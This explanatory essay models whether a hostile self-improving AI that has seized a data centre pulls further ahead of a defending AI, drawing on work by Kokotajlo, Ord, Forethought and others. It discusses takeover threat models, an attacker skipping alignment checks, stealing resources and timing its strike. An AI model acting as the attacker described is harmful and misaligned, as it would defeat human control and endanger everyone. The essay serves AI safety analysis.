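# Whether the capability gap between an attacking AI and a defending AI widens or closes when both improve themselves

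## What does it mean for one AI to be behind another?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system does the research that produces a more capable successor, which then does the same research better. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, describes this as an accelerating feedback loop in which capability that used to double every year might come to double every month. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI systems can do all of AI research and development, better software could plausibly bring faster and faster progress without new hardware. Researchers use the term "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If one AI in that period is hostile and another works to stop it, the outcome may depend a good deal on which is ahead, by how much, and whether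 the gap grows or shrinks as both improve.

Suppose an AI whose aims differ from those of its developers has taken over a data centre and intends to seize control of much more. We call this AI, together with its hardware and any human backers, the attacker. A second AI, the defender, works for a group of companies and governments that want to prevent the seizure. The attacker reached a level of ability in January that the defender will reach in April, so the defender is three months behind. Both now use most of their hardware to design their own successors. The defender's backers want to know whether three months is a large gap.

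How far an AI that is three months behind trails in capability depends on how much AI improves in three months. Measuring that gap requires treating capability as a single number, which is a simplification, since a real system can lead in hacking and trail in biology or persuasion.

### Three measures of a lead

The time lag is how long ago the attacker had the capability that the defender has now. The relative gap is the attacker's capability divided by the defender's. The absolute gap is the attacker's capability minus the defender's.

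A short calculation connects the time lag to the relative gap. Suppose the attacker's capability doubles every T months and the time lag is L months. By definition, the defender stands today where the attacker stood L months ago. Since then the attacker has doubled its capability L/T times. So the number of doublings between the two is the time lag divided by the doubling time, and

relative gap = 2^(L/T).

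A four-month lag is a capability gap of a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, and a factor of 16 if it doubles every month. For the defender three months behind, the factor is about 1.7 at the slower pace and 8 at the faster one.

| Time lag | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 1.68 | 2.83 | 8 |
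| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The formula holds whatever caused the lag and however fast the defender is improving, because it depends only on the attacker's progress over the last L months. If the attacker's pace changed during those months, one counts the doublings it actually made. The formula does not predict how L will change. To hold the relative gap at 2 while the doubling time falls from four months to one, the defender has to cut its lag from four months to one. If the lag falls by a smaller proportion than the doubling time, the relative gap widens, even though the defender is fewer months behind.

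The absolute gap, the relative gap and the time lag between two AIs can move in different directions. Suppose the attacker scores 200 on some scale, the defender scores 100, and capability doubles every four months, so the defender is four months behind. Progress then speeds up until capability doubles every month, by which time the attacker might score 4,000 and the defender 1,000. The lag has halved to two months, but the relative gap has doubled from 2 to 4 and the absolute gap has grown from 100 to 3,000. If progress instead never speeds up and the scores reach 1,500 and 1,000, the absolute gap grows fivefold, while the relative gap falls to 1.5 and the lag to a little over two months. The CDC, the US public health agency, warns that measures of a health disparity can likewise differ in direction as well as in size, and it advises reporting both absolute and relative measures.

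Another weakness of the absolute gap is that AI capability has no natural unit. On a scale that adds one point for every doubling, an attacker with 16 times the defender's capability stays four points ahead as long as the factor stays at 16. The same lead grows without limit as both sides improve if the scale measures capability directly. The time lag, which is the measure people quote most often, does not depend on the choice of scale, but on its own it doesn't show how unequal the two sides are.

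### Leads in ideas and leads in clock time

A well-known argument about takeoff got this point wrong, and its author found the error himself. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) asked whether a single AI project could gain the power to take over the world, usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", even if AI progress is gradual and spread over many projects. He took his view of gradual progress from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

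Kokotajlo argued from military history that, on several occasions in the last 300 years, one state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, moved to 1910, would have had roughly a 90% chance of beating everyone else combined. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead once did, and leads of that length are not unusual in technology. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo concluded that even in a gradual takeoff there was at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

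The obvious objection was that such a project would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which each project produces innovations at some rate and either publishes or hoards them. Each can use its own hoard and everything public. The project with the biggest hoard can therefore use more innovations than any single rival, even though its rivals jointly produce more, and its lead over the runner-up keeps growing because it invents faster. If the rate of invention also rises with the number of innovations a project can use, as it would under recursive self-improvement, the lead grows faster still. On whether a hoard could last, he thought that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions that would not speed up 10- or 100-fold, and he noted that DeepMind's parent company had covered its losses for years.

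In early 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the core of this argument. He wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused leads measured in hoarded ideas with leads measured in clock time, and that as far as he could tell, none of the original post's critics had noticed. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

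Kokotajlo reworked the toy model to show the difference between a lead in ideas and a lead in time. Each project now makes progress in proportion to the ideas it can use. Suppose first that every project keeps its ideas to itself. A leader with 200 ideas and a follower with 100, each doubling its stock every year, will have 400 and 200 a year later. The lead in ideas has grown from 100 to 200, but the follower is still exactly one year behind. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that speed up one after the other on a motorway ramp. The distance between them increases, but a car that entered three seconds before the other is still three seconds ahead on the motorway.

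The two cars show how the three measures can differ. Suppose the second car sets off three seconds after the first, and both accelerate steadily at 3 metres per second squared. Six seconds after the first car sets off, it has covered 54 metres and the second 13.5, so the first is 40.5 metres ahead and has gone four times as far. Six seconds later, the distances are 216 and 121.5 metres. The lead has grown to 94.5 metres and the ratio has dropped below 1.8, while the delay is still three seconds. With the doubling ideas, by contrast, the ratio stayed at 2. So when the delay is fixed, the relative gap shrinks if growth is slower than exponential and widens if it is faster.

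Kokotajlo's second case changed his mind. In it, the leading project discovers only 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90% from public discoveries open to all. As progress speeds up, its lead grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks dramatically when measured in time. For example, suppose the leader has 300 ideas and the follower has 200 and gains 100 a year, so the follower is one year behind. The pace then rises tenfold. Over the next year, the leader gains 1,000 ideas, 900 of them public, while the follower gains the same 900 and finds another 90 itself. The leader is now 110 ideas ahead instead of 100, but the follower is gaining 990 ideas a year and can cover 110 in about 40 days.

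Kokotajlo concluded that when the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century. He thought this was nearly the opposite of his original conclusion. One reader replied that the claim in the title survived, since the correction only changes how large a lead has to be. Another asked whether the ability to take over the world depends on the lead in ideas anyway. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and called his model "a bit janky" because it tied that ability to clock time and then let the amount needed shrink as progress sped up.

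The second reader is right that if the lead a conqueror needs shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, a fixed stock of hoarded ideas is worth as much when progress is fast as when it is slow. But it doesn't follow that a lead will last the same number of months when everything moves 30 times faster. A project that is one year ahead today and keeps only its present hoard would then be 12 days ahead, and by Kokotajlo's own rule it would need a full year.

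When an attacker and a defender both improve themselves, whether the time lag between them shrinks depends mainly on how much of their progress is shared. If they mostly read the same published research, the lag should shrink as progress speeds up. If each does nearly all its research itself and in secret, the lag persists. Self-improvement pushes towards the second situation, because each system does more of its own research. Kokotajlo remained somewhat worried for this reason. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive advantage.

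In the discussion under the 2019 post, Christiano had objected to a different step, arguing that a project gains more from trading its innovations than from hoarding them. Companies let others use their technology because the payments fund further research, so a project that refuses to sell ends up with less money and computing hardware, and falls behind. Kokotajlo replied that investors or a government could support such a project for several years. The two turned out to agree about states. Kokotajlo's review quotes Christiano as accepting that a great power could plausibly build a technological lead large enough to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. But Kokotajlo was thinking of a corporation, probably one that its own AI systems had already taken over, that captures a government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it. Christiano's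 objection has some force for an attacker in hiding, which cannot openly sell what it invents, but less if the attacker can steal money or hardware, or earn them under a false name.

Christiano does not expect one AI project to pull far ahead of the others. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page in the personal wiki Issawiki, guesses that this is because the runners-up will have AI almost as capable, can fight back with it, and will soon reach the leader's present level, though the leader will have moved on by then. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped now, and it can stay short for years without the follower ever catching up.

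### What decides whether the gap grows

The same head start can shrink or grow. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled two competing economies with advanced AI and ran the model thousands of times with different parameters. In some runs, the spread of technology and the slow adjustment of capital eroded the early lead. In others, the feedback from capability to deployment to investment passed a critical threshold, and even a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. Sytsma does not forecast which outcome is more likely, and the model leaves out AI systems that escape control, so it fits rival states better than an attacker and a defender. For two self-improving AI systems, the outcome depends on the returns to self-improvement, resources, copying and delays for safety.

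Returns are the further capability that a given amount of research yields. If each improvement speeds up the search for the next by enough, the doubling time keeps falling, and an AI that stays a fixed time behind another trails it by a growing ratio in capability. If new ideas become harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, the doubling time lengthens, and the same lag amounts to a shrinking ratio.

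The main resource is compute, the hardware available for training and running AI systems. In a policy paper on competition with China, the AI company Anthropic calls it "the most important ingredient" for developing the most advanced models. A defender that trails in capability but has more compute can run more experiments and more copies of itself. It may then take less time than the attacker did to advance from one level of capability to the next, which would shrink its lag.

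A follower can usually copy an advance in less time than it took to discover. Diffusion is the spread of the leader's advances to the follower by any route, including publication, imitation, leaks, theft, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. However, the follower cannot copy what the leader has not yet made. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* said that distillation keeps the copier behind the frontier, but that even a steady gap of six to nine months becomes a concern once the copier's own models cross certain thresholds of ability. The lag can therefore stay the same while the follower becomes dangerous or, if the follower is the defender, becomes good enough to defend.

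Safety delay is the time an AI spends making sure that its successor will still pursue the intended aims. Suppose both sides need two months to produce each new generation, and the defender then spends two more weeks on checks that the attacker skips. The defender falls two weeks further behind with each generation, so a lag of three months grows to about five after four generations. The attacker may not be able to skip the checks, though, because a successor built without them might not share the attacker's aims.

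## If the defender follows the attacker's path at a fixed delay, does the gap grow?

Suppose the two sides have equal hardware and equal skill at research, and neither can copy the other. Each AI's rate of improvement then depends only on how capable it already is. The defender moves through every level of capability at the speed the attacker did, so a defender that starts three months behind stays three months behind. Whether the relative gap in capability grows depends on how strongly an AI's capability speeds up its research.

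### The growth law

Most mathematical work on recursive self-improvement starts from an equation that links an AI's rate of improvement to its present capability, A:

rate of improvement = k × A^p.

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the feedback exponent p determines how much faster a more capable AI improves. Doubling an AI's capability, A, multiplies its rate of improvement by 2^p, so the rate stays the same at p = 0, doubles at p = 1 and quadruples at p = 2.

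Each doubling of capability requires twice the gain of the one before, and the AI improves 2^p times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long. At p = 1/2 that is about 1.4 times as long, so the percentage growth rate falls. At p = 1 every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. At p = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes 2.9 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 5.8 months. The curve then has a vertical asymptote, a date on which capability in the model becomes infinite, as it does for every p above 1. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, since frictions in finite systems typically bend the curve into an S-shape well before the asymptote. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone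 working on these models expects infinite capability. The law can still describe growth over a large range of capability before it fails.

Ord traces the exponent to economics. In a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, the rate of technological progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ. This is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. It also depends on the existing level of technology raised to the power 1 − β, where β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, and let A be the efficiency of their software. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to A, so A enters the equation twice and the two powers add up to

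p = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra research labour outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Which is larger has to be measured. Ord treats the result as something of a lower bound because A here is efficiency rather than intelligence, and an AI could also direct its research at becoming more intelligent.

### What a three-month delay becomes

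Solving the growth law gives a formula for the relative gap in each case. Below p = 1, capability is proportional to s^(1/(1−p)), where s is the time since the formula puts capability at zero. The defender is at the point the attacker had reached L months earlier, so

relative gap = (s / (s − L))^(1/(1−p)).

As s grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the relative gap shrinks towards 1 with it. At p = 1 the doubling time T never changes, and the relative gap stays at 2^(L/T). Above p = 1 it is easier to count backwards from the asymptote. If the attacker has m months left, the defender has m + L, and

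relative gap = (1 + L/m)^(1/(p−1)).

This grows without limit as m approaches zero.

Suppose the defender is three months behind and the attacker's capability is now growing at a rate that would double it in four months, or about 17.3% a month with continuous compounding. Then s is now 11.5 months at p = 1/2, and the asymptote is 5.8 months away at p = 2. The figures in the table are calculated from the three formulas, not taken from a published forecast.

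| Time from now | Relative gap at p = 1/2 | At p = 1 | At p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.83 | 1.68 | 1.52 |
| 3 months | 1.59 | 1.68 | 2.08 |
| 4.8 months (1 month before the p = 2 asymptote) | 1.50 | 1.68 | 4 |
| 5.5 months (a quarter of a month before it) | 1.47 | 1.68 | 13 |
| 12 months | 1.31 | 1.68 | past the asymptote |
| 36 months | 1.14 | 1.68 | past the asymptote |

The first row differs between columns because the same current pace follows different past growth in each. If growth has been speeding up, the attacker improved more slowly over the last three months than it does now, so the gap between it and the defender is smaller.

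The ratio changes because the two sides grow at different percentage rates. Dividing the growth law by A gives a percentage rate of k × A^(p−1). At p = 2, an attacker four times as capable as the defender has four times the defender's percentage growth rate. At p = 1/2, a defender with a quarter of the attacker's capability has twice the attacker's percentage rate. The two cars in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* fit p = 1/2 if they accelerate steadily, because the speed of such a car is proportional to the square root of the distance it has covered.

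The absolute gap can grow even as the ratio between the two scores shrinks. If the attacker has 100 points today and p = 1/2, the defender has 55, and after three years the scores are about 1,697 and 1,489. The gap has grown from 45 points to about 207, although the attacker is now only 14% ahead. The absolute gap grows whenever p is positive, because the more capable side then adds more points each month. It stays constant at p = 0 and shrinks only if p is negative.

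At p = 2, a quarter of a month before the attacker's asymptote, the attacker has about 2,300 points and the defender has 178. Even on the date of the asymptote, the defender has only 192, less than twice what the attacker has today. Yet the defender's catch-up time is still three months, however many doublings separate them. The defender's difficulty is lasting those three months against an opponent that may be many times more capable.

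The change is much slower when p is close to 1. At p = 1.1, with the same starting pace, the asymptote is almost five years away. The relative gap begins at 1.66 and reaches only 1.9 after one year and 3.6 after three. At p = 0.9, it falls from 1.71 to 1.55 after one year and 1.38 after three. Whether the exponent is slightly above or below 1 would therefore make little difference to the defender in a takeoff that lasts a few months, but it would matter a good deal in one that lasts several years.

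Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same mathematics to national economies. If the US economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times the size. But if AI lets countries turn output into more labour, which produces more output, growth might become faster than exponential. In a model that follows the p = 2 curve, the largest economy's share of world output keeps rising and could eventually exceed 99%. A smaller economy in this model is at an earlier point on the same curve, so a difference in size is equivalent to a difference in date. An economy half the leader's size would take twice as long to reach its asymptote.

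Forethought considers this conclusion tentative and notes that most economists do not expect advanced AI to accelerate growth much. It also raises two objections that are relevant to an attacker and a defender. First, countries that trade grow as one economy, so a leader with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with each other. Second, countries that are behind can copy the leader's discoveries, an objection Forethought finds fairly convincing. The fixed-delay model assumes that a country's growth depends only on its own size, which is not true if countries trade or copy each other.

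### When the delay itself changes

The delay stays fixed only if nothing that affects the pace of research changes with the date. Computing hardware does change, and a model by the economist Li Gan can show how much that matters. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability on an index from 0, for an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Over that range, research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute. The leader's research capacity also doubles every year because its hardware grows. At full speed, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, with the first half taking about 15 months and the second about three.

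The follower in Gan's model depends heavily on copying, but the leader's equation can also describe a follower that copies nothing. If that follower repeats the leader's path exactly six months later, hardware included, the gap on the index starts at 0.06, grows to 0.20 after a year, and reaches 0.71 when the leader finishes.

If the follower has the same hardware as the leader on every date, instead of the hardware the leader had six months earlier, it reaches each level of capability with more compute than the leader had at that level. By the same equation, it finishes 1.7 months after the leader instead of six. But when the leader finishes, the follower is 0.39 behind in capability, more than six times as far as at the start. So growing hardware can cut the time lag by more than two thirds while the capability gap widens. Gan presents the inputs as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates.

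### The result depends on how capability is measured

Whether growth counts as exponential depends partly on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On that measure, the same progress is exponential.

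Suppose two chess programs improve from ratings of 2,000 and 1,900 to ratings of 3,000 and 2,900. The ratio of their ratings moves closer to 1, but the stronger program's odds of winning are still about 1.8 to 1. Those odds are the ratio of the programs' strengths, which is more useful for a contest because it measures who is likely to win. Nobody has a comparable scale for a struggle between two AI systems over data centres, money and weapons, so a rising ratio on some other scale does not necessarily mean the attacker is more likely to win.

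Whether there is an asymptote depends less on the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. The exception is when one measure can grow forever and the other cannot. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. This becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%, which may be only a small improvement on 99.9%. If the attacker fails once in 10,000 tasks and the defender once in 1,000, the attacker goes ten times as long between failures, but their success rates are 99.99% and 99.9%. That difference would hardly matter for many tasks, but it could in a break-in where a single error raises the alarm.

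### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote, although this can't happen when the rate of improvement is proportional to a power of A. If the rate is instead proportional to A × log A, growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of capability itself grows exponentially. Capability then eventually exceeds any exponential but is finite on every date. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they benefit slightly from each other's work.

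A defender at a fixed delay can fall far behind even if growth has no vertical asymptote. Suppose the doubling time is four months today and halves every six months, which is doubly exponential growth. A three-month lag leaves the defender behind by a factor of 1.55 at the start, 5.8 after a year and more than 1,100 after two years, when capability doubles in about a week.

Ord also gives a milder example, in which an AI's capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite, though someone who knows only the power law might conclude that an asymptote is coming. The relative gap between the attacker and a defender three months behind on this path would widen by about 35% every month.

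In all these cases, the relative gap widens if the attacker's percentage growth rate is higher now than it was L months ago, because the defender is now growing at that earlier rate. Whether the attacker's growth later approaches an asymptote, becomes steadily exponential or stops does not affect how the gap changes this month.

Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can show whether an asymptote lies ahead, because faster growth at one stage can make up for slow growth at another. If the defender's backers can observe the attacker's recent growth, they can still learn from it whether the gap is widening, but not how far it will widen.

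### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can begin its own research. The time this takes is called the generation time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the generation time determines whether an asymptote is possible.

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, however small, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date. Each one adds a finite amount of capability, so capability on that date is finite. For instance, if each generation adds A² to the previous capability A and always takes the same time, capability grows doubly exponentially but has no asymptote. The continuous version of the same rule, the p = 2 law, does have one.

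An asymptote requires generations to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. This happens if they last half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which adds up to one year. If they instead last one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. Capability must also rise without an upper bound, though each gain can be smaller than the last. Ord concludes that an asymptote comes almost entirely from shorter generations rather than bigger improvements.

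Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case of this kind in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. If AI systems did the research behind these doublings, each doubling would also double the researchers' speed and halve the time to the next doubling. The doublings would take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, and computing speed would become infinite after four years.

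With a three-month lag, the defender is never more than one generation behind during the first 45 months of those four years. At 45 months the attacker completes its fourth generation, and it completes all the later ones in the remaining three months. When the attacker finishes its tenth generation, the defender has not yet finished its fourth. Because the generations get shorter, a delay fixed in months covers a growing number of them. The relative gap follows the p = 2 formula, apart from the jumps between one generation and the next.

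If generation time does not change, the lag stays at a fixed number of generations, which may be less than one. Suppose each generation takes four months and doubles capability. A defender three months behind then faces an attacker twice as capable for three months, matches it for one month, and falls behind again when the attacker's next generation is ready. The factor of 1.68 in the table averages these two situations. An attacker that knew this would do best to strike soon after finishing a new generation, and a defender would be safest just after finishing its own.

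### Where the widening stops

Ord thinks generation time is highly unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. Some ways for AI to improve itself take much longer than others. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades, and finding a better way to pretrain a model takes months. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains from rewriting it would probably soon run out if the model stayed the same. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise finds the shortest delays in software, where the slow step is training new models, and the longest in chip production, where the slow step is building new factories.

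Once generation time reaches its minimum, the size of the gap depends on how many generations fit into the lag. If each generation takes a week and doubles capability, a defender three months behind trails by about 13 generations, or a factor of roughly 8,000. That ratio stays constant as long as each generation multiplies capability by the same factor, but it grows if that factor keeps increasing.

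The length of the development cycle also limits acceleration in a different model, presented in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026). In this model, R is the ratio of how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity to how quickly further research gets harder. If R is above 1, each small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. More research effort speeds this up at first, but the gain cannot grow by more than about a factor of R per cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can double no faster than about once every six months, whatever the effort.

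Burtsev's simulations show how much this feedback could matter to a defender. They use a six-month delay and two illustrative thresholds, one for broadly competent AI and one for substantially more capable AI. The leader takes 72 years to go from the lower threshold to the higher one with no feedback, 11.8 years with weak feedback above the critical point, and about five and a half months with the strongest feedback in the paper. With the strongest feedback, a defender six months behind would reach the lower threshold only after the attacker had passed the higher one. With weak feedback, the defender would reach the lower threshold more than 11 years before the attacker passed the higher one. Burtsev chose the feedback values to show different kinds of behaviour, since nobody has measured the feedback directly.

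Ord lists as a danger of self-improvement that it would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The gap can widen even if long-run growth is no faster than exponential. For example, if self-improvement only made progress ten times as fast, capability would double every 12 days instead of every four months. A leader that stayed three months ahead would then be about 180 times as capable as its rival, instead of 1.68 times.

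However, the lag stays at three months only if each side speeds up when it reaches a certain level of capability. If a published method sped up both sides on the same day, the lag would shrink and the relative gap would stay the same. Ord also doubts the most extreme outcomes. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he argued that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid escalation in AI capability.

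If it does, he thinks growth would plausibly be exponential at first, at the speed of human research. It would then accelerate as AI took over the research and generations got shorter. Once generations could not get any shorter, growth would be exponential again but much faster, until it leveled off as capability neared some limit. At a fixed delay of three months, the relative gap would stay constant at first, widen during the acceleration and then hold at its larger value. It would shrink only when the attacker slowed down near the limit, so the defender would be in the most danger between the acceleration and that slowdown.

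## Do measured returns to AI research point to a widening gap?

A fixed lag becomes a growing relative gap if the feedback exponent p is above 1 and a shrinking one if p is below 1. Nobody can measure p directly, because it describes AI systems that do all of their own research, and no such system exists yet. Researchers instead estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown.

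### From past research to the exponent

The estimates depend on the two parameters of Jones's equation: λ, which reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work, and β, which reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. If β is 1, a team of constant size adds the same amount of efficiency every year, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last.

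Suppose that research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady percentage rates. More researchers speed up progress and harder ideas slow it down, and the percentage rate of progress stays constant only if the two effects cancel. This happens when λ times the growth rate of research equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research = λ/β.

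The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If efficiency grows at 30% a year and cumulative research at 20%, r is 1.5.

When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, p = 1 + λ − β. Since λ is r times β,

p = 1 + β(r − 1).

So r and p cross 1 at the same point, where λ equals β. But r alone does not determine p. At r = 2, p is 1.5 if researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1, β = 0.5), but only 1.25 if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25. Because λ is at most 1 and β is positive, p stays below 2. The p = 2 curve, on which a three-month lag becomes a factor of 13 within five and a half months, is therefore a limiting case that would require no duplication and ideas that never get harder to find.

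Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while Forethought uses it for the returns λ/β. The two values can differ considerably when they are below 1. An r of 0.5 in Ord's notation means p = 0.5, but in Forethought's notation, with λ = 1, it means p = 0, where the AI's rate of improvement never rises. From here on, r means the returns to research, λ/β.

### What the history of software shows

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for five areas of software. Their best data came from the chess program Stockfish, where they found statistically significant evidence that more research effort led to more progress. They estimated r for Stockfish at 0.825, too low for growth to accelerate. Their central estimates for the other four areas are higher, but the ranges are very wide.

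| Area | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The range for r lies entirely above 1 only for logic solvers, which don't typically use deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Computer vision is the closest match to today's AI, but its research effort was measured by counting people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. That count misses any change in how good the average researcher was. Erdil and colleagues also warn that simply dividing one growth rate by the other can overstate r, and that it probably does so substantially for chess.

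Forethought nevertheless argues that r for modern AI is probably higher than these figures. As a cross-check, it looks at algorithms in general, whose median efficiency on large problems has improved by 28% a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees have grown by roughly 7% a year. These rates imply an r of about 4, though Forethought advises treating this estimate with particular caution. It then adjusts upwards because the estimates leave out some kinds of progress. Better fine-tuning and scaffolding multiply the gains from better training, and might raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities, as well as getting existing ones with less compute, might double it again.

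Forethought's best guess after these adjustments is an r of about 1 to 4. Most of the excess over 1 comes from the adjustments, which are judgements rather than measurements. Another weakness is that the vision data track the cost of training a system, while the number of AI researchers that a given computer can run depends on the cost of running one. Forethought responds that the cost of running image recognition systems halved every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, close to the 16 months for training them.

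Even if r is above 1 today, it can't stay there forever, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and at that limit r would be zero. Forethought sees no reason to expect the limit to lie just above the first AI that can automate research, since training such an AI will probably take far more computation than a person's brain performs from birth to adulthood. It also points out that the sooner automation arrives, the less time r will have had to fall.

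### More capable researchers or just more of them

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

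Tadepalli's model separates coverage from efficiency. Coverage, which Tadepalli calls capability, is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If AI covers half the tasks, people must do the other half, and even unlimited compute would raise research output only about sixfold under the model's assumption about how poorly one task substitutes for another. At 90% coverage, the ceiling is about 370-fold. But if coverage grows while efficiency does not, the same compute is divided among more tasks, leaving less for each.

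Tadepalli estimates the returns on coverage from time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons on METR's software and research tasks have doubled every four to seven months. This trend, combined with an assumption about how many research tasks are very long, gives returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Existing measurements of algorithmic progress give returns on efficiency of 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

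Whether growth accelerates depends on the lower of the two returns, which was the return to efficiency in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Growth became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Growth accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

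### Research needs experiments as well as thinking

Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need to test their ideas. A common objection to an intelligence explosion is that the compute for testing would become the bottleneck. Millions of AI researchers could propose better algorithms, but on fixed hardware they would have to wait to test them.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when growth accelerates at different elasticities. If the elasticity is above 1, better thinking can replace experiments, and growth accelerates when r is above 1, as before. If it is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in research, so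 if labour and compute weigh equally, r must exceed 2. If it is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually caps research effort, and growth can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The data cover 27 company-years and give an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a serious bottleneck.

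But useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the scarce input is the number of experiments close to frontier scale. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of compute got cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

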